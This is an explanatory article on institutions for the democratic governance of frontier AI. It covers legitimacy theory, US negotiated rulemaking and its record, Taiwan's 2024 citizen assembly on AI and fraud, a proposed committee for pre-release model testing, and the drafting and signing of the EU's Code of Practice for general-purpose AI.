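# Institutions for the democratic governance of frontier AI: consensus-building, joint military and civilian rules, and international cooperation

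## What democratic governance of frontier AI requires

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a letter, writing software, summarising a patient's record or operating a computer. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make these models and for now take most of the decisions about them, such as when a model goes on sale and which uses to forbid. Governments have begun to claim a share in those decisions. This raises the question of how they could do so democratically, and with what bodies and powers. The question is older than AI, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from political science and the regulation of other technologies.

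### How a few companies came to hold the knowledge

Developers build a frontier model in stages. They first train a network of adjustable connections on a very large body of text, images and other data. Whenever the network's output is wrong, an algorithm changes the strength of the connections (the "weights"), until the network has learned the patterns in the data. Later stages refine the model's behaviour and add safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Staying at the frontier costs much more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

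Few universities or public laboratories can pay such sums. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of a yearly statistical survey of the field, found that companies produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025. The computing hardware has even fewer owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, though its data miss some owners. It describes OpenAI and Anthropic as almost entirely dependent on these large cloud companies for their computing.

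Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, recalls that a US defence agency set the research agenda for the early internet and federal agencies defined its protocols, so the state still had influence over the base layer when private firms arrived in the 1990s. By contrast, private firms built the base layer of modern AI themselves, with their own capital. Governments therefore lost influence over the technology and, perhaps more importantly, the ability to see where it was going. Companies have since become less open about their models. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, reports that average scores on an index of such disclosure fell from 58 points to 40 in a year, and that the most capable models often come with the least information. The companies' own knowledge is also limited. Kim notes that they enlarge their models, watch what emerges and adjust.

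### One model for the hospital, the hacker and the air force

A dual-use technology serves both civilian and military purposes. Frontier models are dual-use to an unusual degree because training gives them general skills, and the user's request determines how those skills are applied. In 2025 hospitals widely adopted tools that write clinical notes from a patient's visit, and Lynch cites physicians who spent up to 83% less time on such notes. Extracting the important facts from a long, untidy record is just as useful to an intelligence analyst. A model that finds software flaws can help a company repair its systems or a criminal break into them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that criminal groups and attackers with links to states already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Davutoğlu's *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power* lists military uses that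 include logistics, the coordination of autonomous systems and strategic simulation.

Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, prefers the word "omni-use" for AI because a user can move from a harmless purpose to a harmful one during a conversation, without redesigning anything. Nuclear technology has a physical marker, the level of uranium enrichment. AI has no such threshold, and no separate peaceful version that a government could license while banning a harmful one. If a law sorts products by purpose, with medical devices under one authority and weapons under another, the same model will fall under both.

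### What institutions do

Institutional infrastructure means the standing bodies, legal powers, procedures and technical capacity through which a society makes, checks and revises decisions. Knight argues in *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus* that AI governance has too little of it. She writes that most parties agree AI should be safe and accountable, but governments make expensive decisions using information from the companies they are trying to govern.

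Civil aviation has a fuller set of governing institutions. The US space agency NASA gathers information through a confidential system, running since 1976, to which pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses. NASA removes their names before the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sees the reports. The FAA sets the standards that an airliner's design must meet and enforces them, as it did in March 2019 when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. A pilot whose licence the FAA revokes can appeal to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, and then to a federal court. The rules also change with experience. After a crash near Buffalo in 2009, Congress had the FAA raise the flying time that most new airline co-pilots need from 250 hours to 1,500.

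A state can do much of this without building the technology itself. Kim observes that when genetically modified crops reached farms in the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks, and who had to demonstrate safety beforehand, all without setting up rival biotechnology programmes. Kim thinks the same approach can work for AI, though under harder conditions, partly because regulators would have to test systems whose abilities their makers discover only after building them.

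### What makes a decision democratic

None of these functions is democratic in itself; an authoritarian state can also collect accident reports and ground aircraft. To tell the difference, scholars usually start with a distinction that the political scientist Fritz Scharpf drew in 1970. A government has input legitimacy when citizens express their demands, chiefly through elections, and those in power respond. It has output legitimacy when its laws solve the problems that people want solved. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) links the pair to Abraham Lincoln's formula of government by, of and for the people, and adds throughput legitimacy, which it calls governing *with* the people. This is the quality of the procedure between input and output, and it depends on whether the procedure is efficient and transparent, whether anyone can hold the officials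 to account, and whether outsiders can get a hearing.

Suppose a country wants a rule that no company may release a model until an outside laboratory has tested whether it helps people make biological weapons. The rule's input legitimacy depends on whether the people who would bear the risk had a say, directly or through elected representatives. Its throughput legitimacy depends on whether officials published the drafts and gave reasons, and whether a small company or a patients' group got the same access as a large developer. Its output legitimacy depends on whether the test catches dangerous models, which is far from certain, because tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do afterward.

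Participation, good results and sound procedure do not substitute for one another evenly. In 2010 Schmidt hoped that they could reinforce each other, but the 2013 version of *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* is more guarded. In it she argues that strong participation may make up for mediocre results, and good results for thin participation, but a good procedure will do little to reconcile the public to bad policy. A corrupt or biased procedure, however, discredits a decision even when the results are good and participation is wide. Her argument draws on scholarship about the European Union and does not measure attitudes to AI, but it fits AI governance rather well. Nobody votes for an AI testing laboratory, so its legitimacy would have to come from its results and procedures, and its input legitimacy from the legislature that set it up.

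Schmidt's article also distinguishes transparency from accountability, which AI companies' publications tend to conflate. Transparency means that citizens can see the information, while accountability also requires a specific forum that scrutinises decision-makers, as the European Parliament does with EU commissioners. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Publishing these plans provides transparency, but on Schmidt's definition, companies are accountable only when somebody outside can call them to answer for the plans.

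Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that good performance is not enough. Even a perfectly benevolent system could face a full crisis of legitimacy, because people judge authority by whether they can see who made a rule, follow the reasons and get a credible review. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that it may matter greatly which kind of body adopts a rule and where its authority to do so comes from, so a company's usage policy and a statute can have identical wording but very different standing. However, people do not necessarily trust public bodies to make the rules. Only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, the lowest figure among the countries in a survey that Lynch cites. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* emphasizes contestability, meaning that members of the public can challenge a decision. Many corporate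 participation exercises offer structured consultation instead.

### Expertise, secrecy and speed

Relying on experts improves results but narrows participation. Few voters or legislators can judge whether a test of a model's abilities is any good, and many of those who can are employed by AI companies. Deferring to these experts weakens input legitimacy, but officials who ignore them may write rules that don't work.

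Secrecy mostly damages the procedure. Some of it has a sound purpose, since a full account of how testers got dangerous instructions out of a model would help others do the same. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Davutoğlu is most concerned with a third source, the growing ties between AI companies and defence ministries, which lead to classified evaluations and to coordination inside the executive branch. Citizens cannot contest a decision they do not know about, and a legislature can contest one based on classified evidence only if some of its members have clearance to see that evidence.

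Elections, consultations and court cases take months or years, while new models appear several times a year. Enow's example in *The 30-Day problem* is a Pentagon directive of January 2026 that requires the US military to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. She argues that democracies need not drop their checks to keep up. She proposes that elected representatives set broad limits and let standing expert bodies make quick technical decisions within them, subject to audit. This moves the difficulty to the audit, which needs its own experts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may impose useless or harmful rules, while those who wait for proof may leave society exposed.

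### Regulation and procurement

A government can shape frontier AI as a regulator or as a customer. Regulation sets rules for everyone in a given class, whether or not they do business with the state. When the government buys AI through procurement, the contract's terms bind only the parties to it.

In practice, the terms of government contracts affect much more than the government's own purchases. President Johnson's Executive Order 11246 of 1965 made equal-opportunity hiring a condition of federal contracts, and so reached companies that employed roughly a fifth of American workers. The effect could be stronger with AI, because a developer that must meet a condition for one very large customer may find it cheaper to build the condition into the model for everybody, and contractors pass requirements down to their own suppliers. The Pentagon's 30-day rule doesn't bind any company, but it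 rewards those whose models are ready for military use at release and leaves the military's own testers about a month. Companies can also influence the government through the limits they write into their terms of use, which were the subject of the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

The democratic problem with contract terms is the procedure for setting and revoking them. US agencies must normally publish a proposed regulation and invite comments, but the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 exempts matters relating to public contracts. A separate statute requires comment on general purchasing rules, but not on the terms of a single contract, which officials and the supplier settle between themselves. Such terms are also easy to undo. President Trump revoked Johnson's order in January 2025, after almost sixty years, without a vote in Congress.

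### The case against new institutions

A respectable argument holds that very few of these institutions need to be built. A company whose product leaks its clients' data loses clients. People injured by a product can sue, and courts can apply old principles of negligence to harms that legislators did not foresee. Agencies that already supervise medicines, banks or aircraft know their fields better than a new AI authority would. The economist Wallsten accepts much of this argument for particular applications, where he thinks the tools and often the laws already exist. He also warns that premature rules do more damage in a fast-moving field than in a slow one, because investors and skilled workers adapt to the distortion before anyone can correct it.

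Agencies also tend to end up serving the industries they oversee, a problem known as regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in 1971, arguing that an industry has more at stake in its regulation than any individual member of the public, so it works harder to shape the rules. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled US airline routes and fares from 1938, admitted no new major carrier in the four decades before Congress deregulated the industry. Capture can also happen when an agency depends on the industry's knowledge. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing employees. Frontier AI looks vulnerable to both kinds of capture because there are so few companies and they hold so much of the expertise.

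Much of the disagreement is about whether the danger arises when somebody applies a model or earlier, when a company trains and releases it. A medicines regulator deals with a model only when it enters a clinic, and has no authority over its training. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, from the legal research institute LawAI, concludes that existing powers are broadly insufficient for the US government to oversee AI hardware, the creation of models and their spread. The Federal Trade Commission has partial powers, since it can make rules against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. But LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* notes that this wording dates from 1938 and that statutes older than a technology are full of gaps. US courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of such gaps. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, which makes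 old statutes a weaker basis for new rules.

Courts act after the harm, and the threat of damages deters a company less when a disaster could cost more than the company owns. Competition does not always encourage caution either. Wallsten recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its categorical promise not to train models beyond certain levels of capability without proven safeguards, citing competitive pressure as a reason.

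The fear of capture does not clearly favour waiting to regulate. Wallsten draws on a model by Steven Callander in which policymakers race to learn enough to regulate before the industry gains enough political power to write the rules itself. Delay therefore also raises the risk of capture, though the model does not show by how much. Wallsten proposes a small independent research institute, with about fourteen scholars and $12 million a year, because he considers new government bodies fragile and old ones almost impossible to reform. His objections apply much more strongly to an agency that could decide who may enter the market than to one that only gathers and publishes information.

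### Five questions for any institution

Arguments of this kind are easier to test on actual institutions than to settle in general. Institutions can be compared on five questions: who takes part, who decides, which rules are binding, who checks compliance, and who can reverse a decision.

People often confuse taking part in a decision with having the power to make it. A hundred organisations may comment on a draft that three officials then approve, so it helps to find out whose refusal would have stopped it. Commitments may rest on a statute, a treaty, a contract or only a promise, as with the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026. How binding they are depends in practice on what happens to a party that breaks them. Whoever checks a model needs access to it, enough skill to examine it, and an income that does not depend on what they find.

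A court, a legislature or the next president may have the power to reverse a decision. Mistakes stay in place if this power is too weak, but no company or foreign government will rely on a rule that is too easy to reverse. Some decisions are irreversible. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no authority can recall the copies.

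## Negotiated rulemaking in the United States and citizen deliberation in Taiwan

In a consensus process, the people affected by a decision negotiate a text until none of them still has a serious objection. US federal agencies have had a statutory procedure for this, called negotiated rulemaking, since 1990, which is long enough to judge its record. In 2024, Taiwan's government instead asked several hundred citizens, recruited by random text message, how large online platforms should use AI. These citizens did not draft legislation and had no veto, but most did not have business interests to protect.

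### How an agency negotiates a rule

Normally the staff of a US agency write a regulation, publish it for comment and revise it, and opponents can sue over the result. In *Negotiating Regulations*, the lawyer Philip Harter (1982) proposed that the parties bargain before the agency proposes a rule. He argued that talks would give opponents a reason to resolve their differences early and would lead to better rules. Congress adopted the idea in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 and made the Act permanent in 1996. At a lawyers' panel recorded in FindLaw's *What Next for Negotiated Rulemaking?*, the host introduced Harter as the Act's principal architect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking*, politicians of both parties have supported the procedure, but they have usually encouraged agencies to use it rather than required it.

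An agency can begin by hiring a convener, an impartial outsider who identifies the people the rule would significantly affect, talks to them and reports on whether negotiations could work. The Act, as published on GovInfo, then requires the head of the agency to consider seven factors, including whether the rule would affect a limited number of identifiable interests, whether a balanced committee is reasonably likely to agree within a fixed time, and whether the agency is willing to base its proposal on what the committee agrees.

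The Act defines an interest as a set of parties that have a similar point of view or that the rule would affect in a similar way. Each seat therefore represents a group, and one oil company may speak for several others. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) negotiated a rule on cleaner gasoline in 1991, it chose representatives of the car, oil and renewable-fuel industries and of environmental groups. An agency must publish its list of interests and proposed members, and anybody who feels unrepresented has at least 30 days to apply. The statute, reprinted in EPA's *The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1996* (1996), normally limits a committee to 25 members, at least one of them from the agency. A neutral facilitator chairs the meetings. The agency nominates the facilitator, who cannot be its own negotiator, and the committee must approve the choice.

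Consensus means that every interest represented on the committee agrees, unless the members choose a looser definition. If the committee reaches consensus, it sends the agency a draft rule; otherwise, it can still report the points on which its members agreed. Even a unanimous draft doesn't bind the agency. ACUS's *Negotiated Rulemaking Act*, an overview by the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, notes that the law doesn't require an agency to publish the committee's proposal. If the agency adopts the draft, the public comments on it as usual, and opponents can still challenge the rule in court, where judges must not give it extra deference because it was negotiated.

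### Twelve rules and their lawsuits

Advocates promised that negotiation would save time and prevent lawsuits. In *Assessing Consensus*, Cary Coglianese (1997) tested both claims against the records of all federal agencies from 1983 to 1996. He found 67 negotiated rulemakings. Agencies had abandoned 13, had not yet finished 19, and had issued final rules in 35, which made up less than 0.1 percent of all the rules they issued in the period. These 35 took an average of 835 days from the announcement of the talks to the final rule. The times ranged from 179 days, for a rule on opening drawbridges over the Chicago River, to nearly seven years, for a rule on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, where one party left the talks.

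Coglianese compared negotiated with ordinary rulemaking at the EPA, which had used negotiation most. The agency's twelve completed negotiated rules took 1,013 days on average, about three months less than the 1,108 days that an earlier study had found for 150 substantial EPA rules. Coglianese thought the difference in method could account for the whole gap, because the earlier study counted from an earlier point, when a rule entered the agency's internal tracking system. Including three negotiated rules that the EPA had still not finished raised the average for negotiated rules to at least 1,129 days. Negotiation also took up more of the participants' working time.

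Opponents challenged six of the twelve negotiated rules in court, or 50%. By comparison, Coglianese found that they challenged 26% of EPA rules from 1987 to 1991, and 35% of significant rules under two major statutes from 1980 to 1991. Officials and scholars had repeated for years that 80% of EPA rules were challenged, but Coglianese could trace that figure only to speeches by an EPA administrator, with no analysis behind it.

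The gasoline rule was one of the six. Within ten days of the final rule, the American Petroleum Institute, which had helped negotiate it, sued over the publication of refiners' data, although a trade newsletter had called the committee's agreement nearly "litigation-proof". An association of tank-truck companies also sued. The rule made its members liable for substandard fuel they carried, and nobody on the committee had represented them.

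Harter's reply, *Fear of Commitment*, appeared in the same 1997 issue of the *Duke Law Journal* as the study. He called the findings "meaningless" and objected that counting from official notices made negotiation look slower than it was, because some agencies had published notices on a rule long before they considered negotiating it. Coglianese answered that he had counted only from when an agency announced its plan to negotiate. Harter also pointed out that one of the rules, on leaks from chemical equipment, was delayed because Congress amended the Clean Air Act while the EPA was working on it. Coglianese accepted this but noted that new legislation delays ordinary rules too. Harter later added that the study ignored differences between lawsuits. This is a reasonable point, since only two of the six challenges had reached a judicial decision, and most of the objections to the chemical-equipment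 rule concerned parts that the committee had not negotiated.

Twelve rules are also a small sample. If opponents challenged negotiated rules at the same 35% rate as other significant rules, they would still challenge six or more of the twelve about one time in five. Coglianese's figures don't show that negotiation provokes lawsuits, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that it nearly eliminates them.

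Negotiation may also make participants more satisfied with rulemaking. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) drew on interviews with participants in EPA rulemakings and found that those who had negotiated were more satisfied with the process and the rule than those who had gone through the ordinary procedure. This benefit is close to what Schmidt calls throughput legitimacy. However, Coglianese reports from the earlier rounds of the same interviews that environmental groups were significantly less satisfied with negotiation than other participants. Participants' satisfaction is also not evidence of the views of people like the tank-truck owners, who had no seat in the negotiations.

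### The facial-recognition talks

In all of these negotiations, the agency could write a rule without the committee. The US Commerce Department had no such power when it opened talks in February 2014 on a privacy code for companies that use facial recognition. Adopting the code would be voluntary.

In June 2015 nine consumer and civil-liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, left the talks together. They had wanted a rule that companies should normally get a person's permission before using facial recognition to identify them. They said in a joint statement that industry representatives would not agree on any concrete situation in which a company should have to ask, even when it wanted to identify a stranger on a public street by name. The remaining participants, mostly from industry, published voluntary recommendations a year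 later that did not require consent.

The companies did not need an agreement. Most states already let them use the technology without permission, so every concession would have left them worse off than having no agreement. The advocates also had an alternative. Illinois had required consent for the collection of face scans since 2008, and Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under that statute, far more than breaching any voluntary code would have cost it.

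Coglianese describes the opposite situation at the Grand Canyon. In 1991 the EPA proposed that a nearby power station cut its sulphur emissions by 70%. This was expensive for the owners and too little for environmental groups, so both had a reason to look for something better. Within two months they agreed on a 90% cut, averaged over a full year to make it easier to meet. Irrigation districts that bought the station's electricity had not taken part, and they sued unsuccessfully.

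### Taiwan's assembly

Negotiated rulemaking relies on organised interest groups, and many people whom an AI rule would affect don't belong to one. A citizen assembly instead chooses its members by lottery. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, describes the assembly of March 2024 as a response to fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI-generated likenesses of famous people. Its official subject was wider. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists four topics, which concerned the choice between self-regulation and government supervision and how large platforms should use AI against false information.

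The Ministry of Digital Affairs sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and, in *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, reports 1,760 valid responses, a response rate below 1%. From these the organisers chose a sample that matched the population by sex, age and region, and they recruited people from the digital industry separately. On the afternoon of 23 March, 447 people met online in 44 groups of about ten, including twelve groups of people who worked in digital jobs. Participants received a briefing booklet that experts had reviewed, discussed the topics in two sessions and put questions to a panel of eight specialists. Participedia, an online collection of cases of public participation, notes that 436 of them completed the surveys before and after the event.

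The assembly may have been less representative of Taiwan than officials have suggested. The ministry's own figures show that 88% of participants had a college degree or more, well above the share among Taiwanese adults, and that 93% needed a computer or the internet for their work. Yet a ministry official told British visitors, in a conversation on archive.tw (2024), that the assembly was statistically representative of the whole country, and Tang lists education among the characteristics that the organisers matched. The assembly had few members with little schooling, a group that, like older people, is a frequent target of online fraud.

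AI had a modest part in the discussions. Stanford's software timed the speakers, managed their order, encouraged quiet members to speak and produced live transcripts. The ministry doesn't mention any use of AI to summarise what the groups said. In Tang's account, AI only facilitated, and a member had to persuade the other nine people at the table before an idea went further.

The organisers used deliberative polling, which measures how opinions change after people have had time to learn and talk. It doesn't require them to agree on a text. The ministry's results follow, with the earlier figures calculated from the changes it reports.

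| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear the main responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Platforms that misuse AI should pay substantial fines | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Platforms should suspend offending AI systems until a review | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

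Most of this agreement existed before anybody had deliberated. It also required little compromise, because the survey let participants give the main responsibility to both the platforms and the government, as large majorities did. The informative result is that support for disclosing algorithms fell by 27.5 percentage points from 83% in an afternoon, perhaps because participants had learned that disclosure also helps people who want to evade the algorithms. An ordinary opinion poll would have recorded only the initial support.

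In July 2024 Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law. Large advertising platforms must now verify who places and pays for an advertisement, label deepfakes, and remove fraudulent advertisements after an official notice. A platform that fails to act can share liability for the victims' losses. The assembly probably made it easier to pass a law that the government already wanted. The ministry claims only that the citizens' opinions correspond to a bill the cabinet had recently proposed. The published results support fines and labels for AI-generated content, but contain nothing on verifying advertisers or compensating victims.

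The Taipei Times (2025) reported that by June 2025 the ministry had identified about 120,000 scam advertisements and asked Meta, Google, Line and TikTok to take them down. This count measures enforcement and does not establish whether fraud fell.

AI companies have run similar exercises. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained an experimental model on the result. About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic later applied one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to a commercial model. That year Meta, working with Stanford, held a forum on chatbots with about 1,500 people in four countries, and OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test methods of public input. In each case the company chose the question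 and decided what to do with the answers, as Taiwan's ministry did, but the ministry answers to an elected legislature.

### A committee for testing frontier models

Suppose Congress has authorized the Commerce Department to require pre-deployment evaluation, meaning tests of a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before its release. The department decides to negotiate the rule, and its convener recommends a 21-member committee.

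| Interest | Seats |
|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 1 |
| Developers of frontier models | 4 |
| Smaller developers, including those that publish their models' weights | 2 |
| Cloud companies whose computers would run the tests | 1 |
| Businesses and hospitals that build products on the models | 2 |
| Independent testing laboratories and academic evaluators | 3 |
| Public-health agencies and operators of power and water systems | 3 |
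| Consumer, civil-liberties and labour groups | 4 |
| State governments | 1 |

The cloud companies have a seat because of the tank-truck owners' example. The rule would impose duties on these companies even though it is not mainly about them. Public-health agencies and utilities represent the people who would have to deal with an engineered disease or a cyberattack.

Under the Act's default definition of consensus, any one of the nine interests could block the rule. The department could instead invite members on the understanding that they define consensus at their first meeting as no more than three objections. No single company or campaign group could then block the rule. The four frontier developers could still block it together, as could the four consumer, civil-liberties and labour groups, so neither side could write the text alone.

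The committee would have six months, and the final rule would be due fifteen months after the announcement. This schedule is ambitious, though nine of the 35 rules in Coglianese's study took no longer. Most of those nine dealt with narrower matters, such as student loans or drawbridges.

What happens if the talks fail matters more than the deadline, as the facial-recognition talks showed. Before the first meeting, the department would publish the rule it intends to propose if the committee cannot agree. That rule might require an independent laboratory to test every frontier model for its ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, make the developer wait 60 days for the results, and keep those results confidential. Developers would dislike the wait and public-interest groups would dislike the secrecy, so they might agree to a shorter wait in exchange for a published summary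 of each test. This works only if the developers believe that the department will issue its own rule. A company that expects a court or the next president to overturn that rule can attend the meetings without conceding anything.

The developers would also know far more than anyone else on the committee, and negotiation doesn't make people share what they know. An EPA official told Coglianese that during the talks on chemical leaks he had noticed the industry overlooking a problem with compressors and said nothing. The companies later had to correct the oversight through a lawsuit. On an AI committee, the companies would be more likely to be the ones withholding information. The department could make access to recent test results a condition of a developer's seat and have the three evaluators examine the results, though some of that work would have to be done in closed sessions for security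 reasons. Even so, the committee would be better at deciding who tests, when, and who sees the results than at setting the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

Unequal funding is an easier problem to solve. A large developer can send a lawyer and two engineers to every meeting, while a consumer group may have one person for all of technology policy. If an agency needs members for a balanced committee and they cannot afford to take part, the Act lets it pay their expenses and a reasonable fee for their time. The department could also pay for a technical adviser whom the four public-interest members choose together. Funding would not have kept the nine groups in the facial-recognition talks, because they left for lack of bargaining power. The four public-interest members would have bargaining power on this committee, since four objections would block the text and the department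 would then turn to its own proposal.

A citizen assembly could help with questions that don't require engineering knowledge, such as how long to delay a useful medical model for a safety test. The department could hold one before the negotiations begin and require the committee to respond in writing to the assembly's conclusions. It would need to recruit people without degrees more successfully than Taiwan did, and to make participants choose between conflicting alternatives.

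The hardest objection to answer is that the technology changes quickly. A test that the committee specifies in its second month may be useless by the time the rule takes effect. The usual remedy is to put lasting duties in the rule, such as independent testing and reporting results, and to leave the tests to an annex that the department revises every six months. But much of the rule's effect would then depend on the annex, which the committee never negotiated. The EPA and the oil industry disagreed for years about whether their gasoline agreement covered a second stage of emission limits, and frequent revisions to an annex would lead to many more such disputes. A negotiating committee normally dissolves when the final rule appears, so the department would need a standing body to consult on each revision. The European Union faced the same difficulty on a larger scale when it drafted its Code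 of Practice for general-purpose AI with companies, researchers and civil-society groups.

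## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI products by purpose and had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states added such rules in their final negotiations in 2023, although France, Germany and Italy would have preferred companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The outcome combines both approaches, since the law contains a few short, binding duties for these models and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how to fulfil them.

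European standards bodies normally supply this kind of detail, but they can take years to agree on a standard, so the Code supplies it in the meantime.

### Short duties and a long explanation

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. A provider, meaning a company that puts such a model on the EU market, must document how the model works, both for the authorities and for businesses that build products on it. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of the documentation duties. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

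Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes such a risk when training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or ten trillion trillion. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add smaller models to the group. The provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it, which includes attacking its safeguards to find weaknesses
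- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion

The Act does not specify who should run the tests, or how dangerous a model must be before its provider has to withhold it.

The Code has a chapter on transparency and one on copyright, both for all providers, and a chapter on safety and security for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. Under the safety chapter, a company chooses which levels of risk it will accept and states them in a framework. It then tests each new model against that framework and sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can object that a company's limits are too loose, but it does not license models before they go on sale.

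### What a signature is worth

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the Code, which reduces their paperwork and gives them more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the Act, and the Commission's *General FAQ* adds that they must demonstrate compliance by other means. They could, for example, write their own testing procedures and defend them before the AI Office. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act does let the Commission consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. But signing gives no immunity, because a company that breaks the Code may well be breaking the Act too.

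The Commission could also write common rules itself under Article 56 of the Act if the Code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or turned out to be inadequate. If the talks had failed, the companies would still have had the same statutory duties, and probably rules that officials had written alone. In the American talks on facial recognition, by contrast, a failure to agree left companies free to carry on as before.

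### Thirteen authors and a thousand participants

The AI Office opened the drafting with an online meeting on 30 September 2024. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, puts the number of participants at nearly 1,000. They included model developers, businesses that use the models, associations of authors and publishers, civil-society groups and academics. The AI Office divided the work among four groups, on transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. It appointed thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake, to chair the groups and write the text.

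The chairs published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025. Participants sent written comments on each draft but had little time to prepare them. The chairs' statement in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set a deadline of 30 March, nineteen days after publication, which favoured the large developers over groups with few staff. Despite the short deadline, the final text appeared on 10 July, ten weeks later than the Act required.

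The Code came from a very large consultation rather than a consensus process of the kind US agencies use. The chairs decided what to write, nobody voted on the Code, and no participant could block it. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the text was adequate, a day before the duties took effect.

### How the text changed

The drafts differ most visibly in the risks they list. The first draft named six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, the automation of AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The third draft cut the compulsory list to four by removing discrimination and automated research, and made it optional to consider most other risks, including those to fundamental rights. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to Henna Virkkunen,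 the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, that this narrowed a law elected legislators had already agreed on. The final Code kept the four compulsory risks but also requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights, public health and society when they look for others.

The wording on external evaluation became more exact over successive drafts. The first draft called on companies to ensure "sufficient" independent testing before release, without defining the term. By the third draft this had become a definite duty with exceptions, and the final text allows two. A company may skip the outside test if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full assessment, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none, for instance after a public call lasting twenty business days. In the second case it must allow for the extra uncertainty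 when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few qualified evaluators work outside the companies.

The Code also sets specific deadlines for the Act's requirement to report incidents "without undue delay." A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

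### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted some 26 companies among the first signatories. In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. It also noted that Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list.

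Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. xAI welcomed the safety chapter but considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, Outlook Business (2025) reported. Google signed all three chapters but warned that parts of the Code departed from European copyright law or might expose trade secrets. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

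Meta's refusal to sign the Code matters less than it would under a purely voluntary scheme, because the Act binds Meta anyway. But the AI Office has to judge each non-signatory's methods separately, and the Code would have been much less useful to the Office if a few more companies of Meta's size had refused.

### Two opposite complaints

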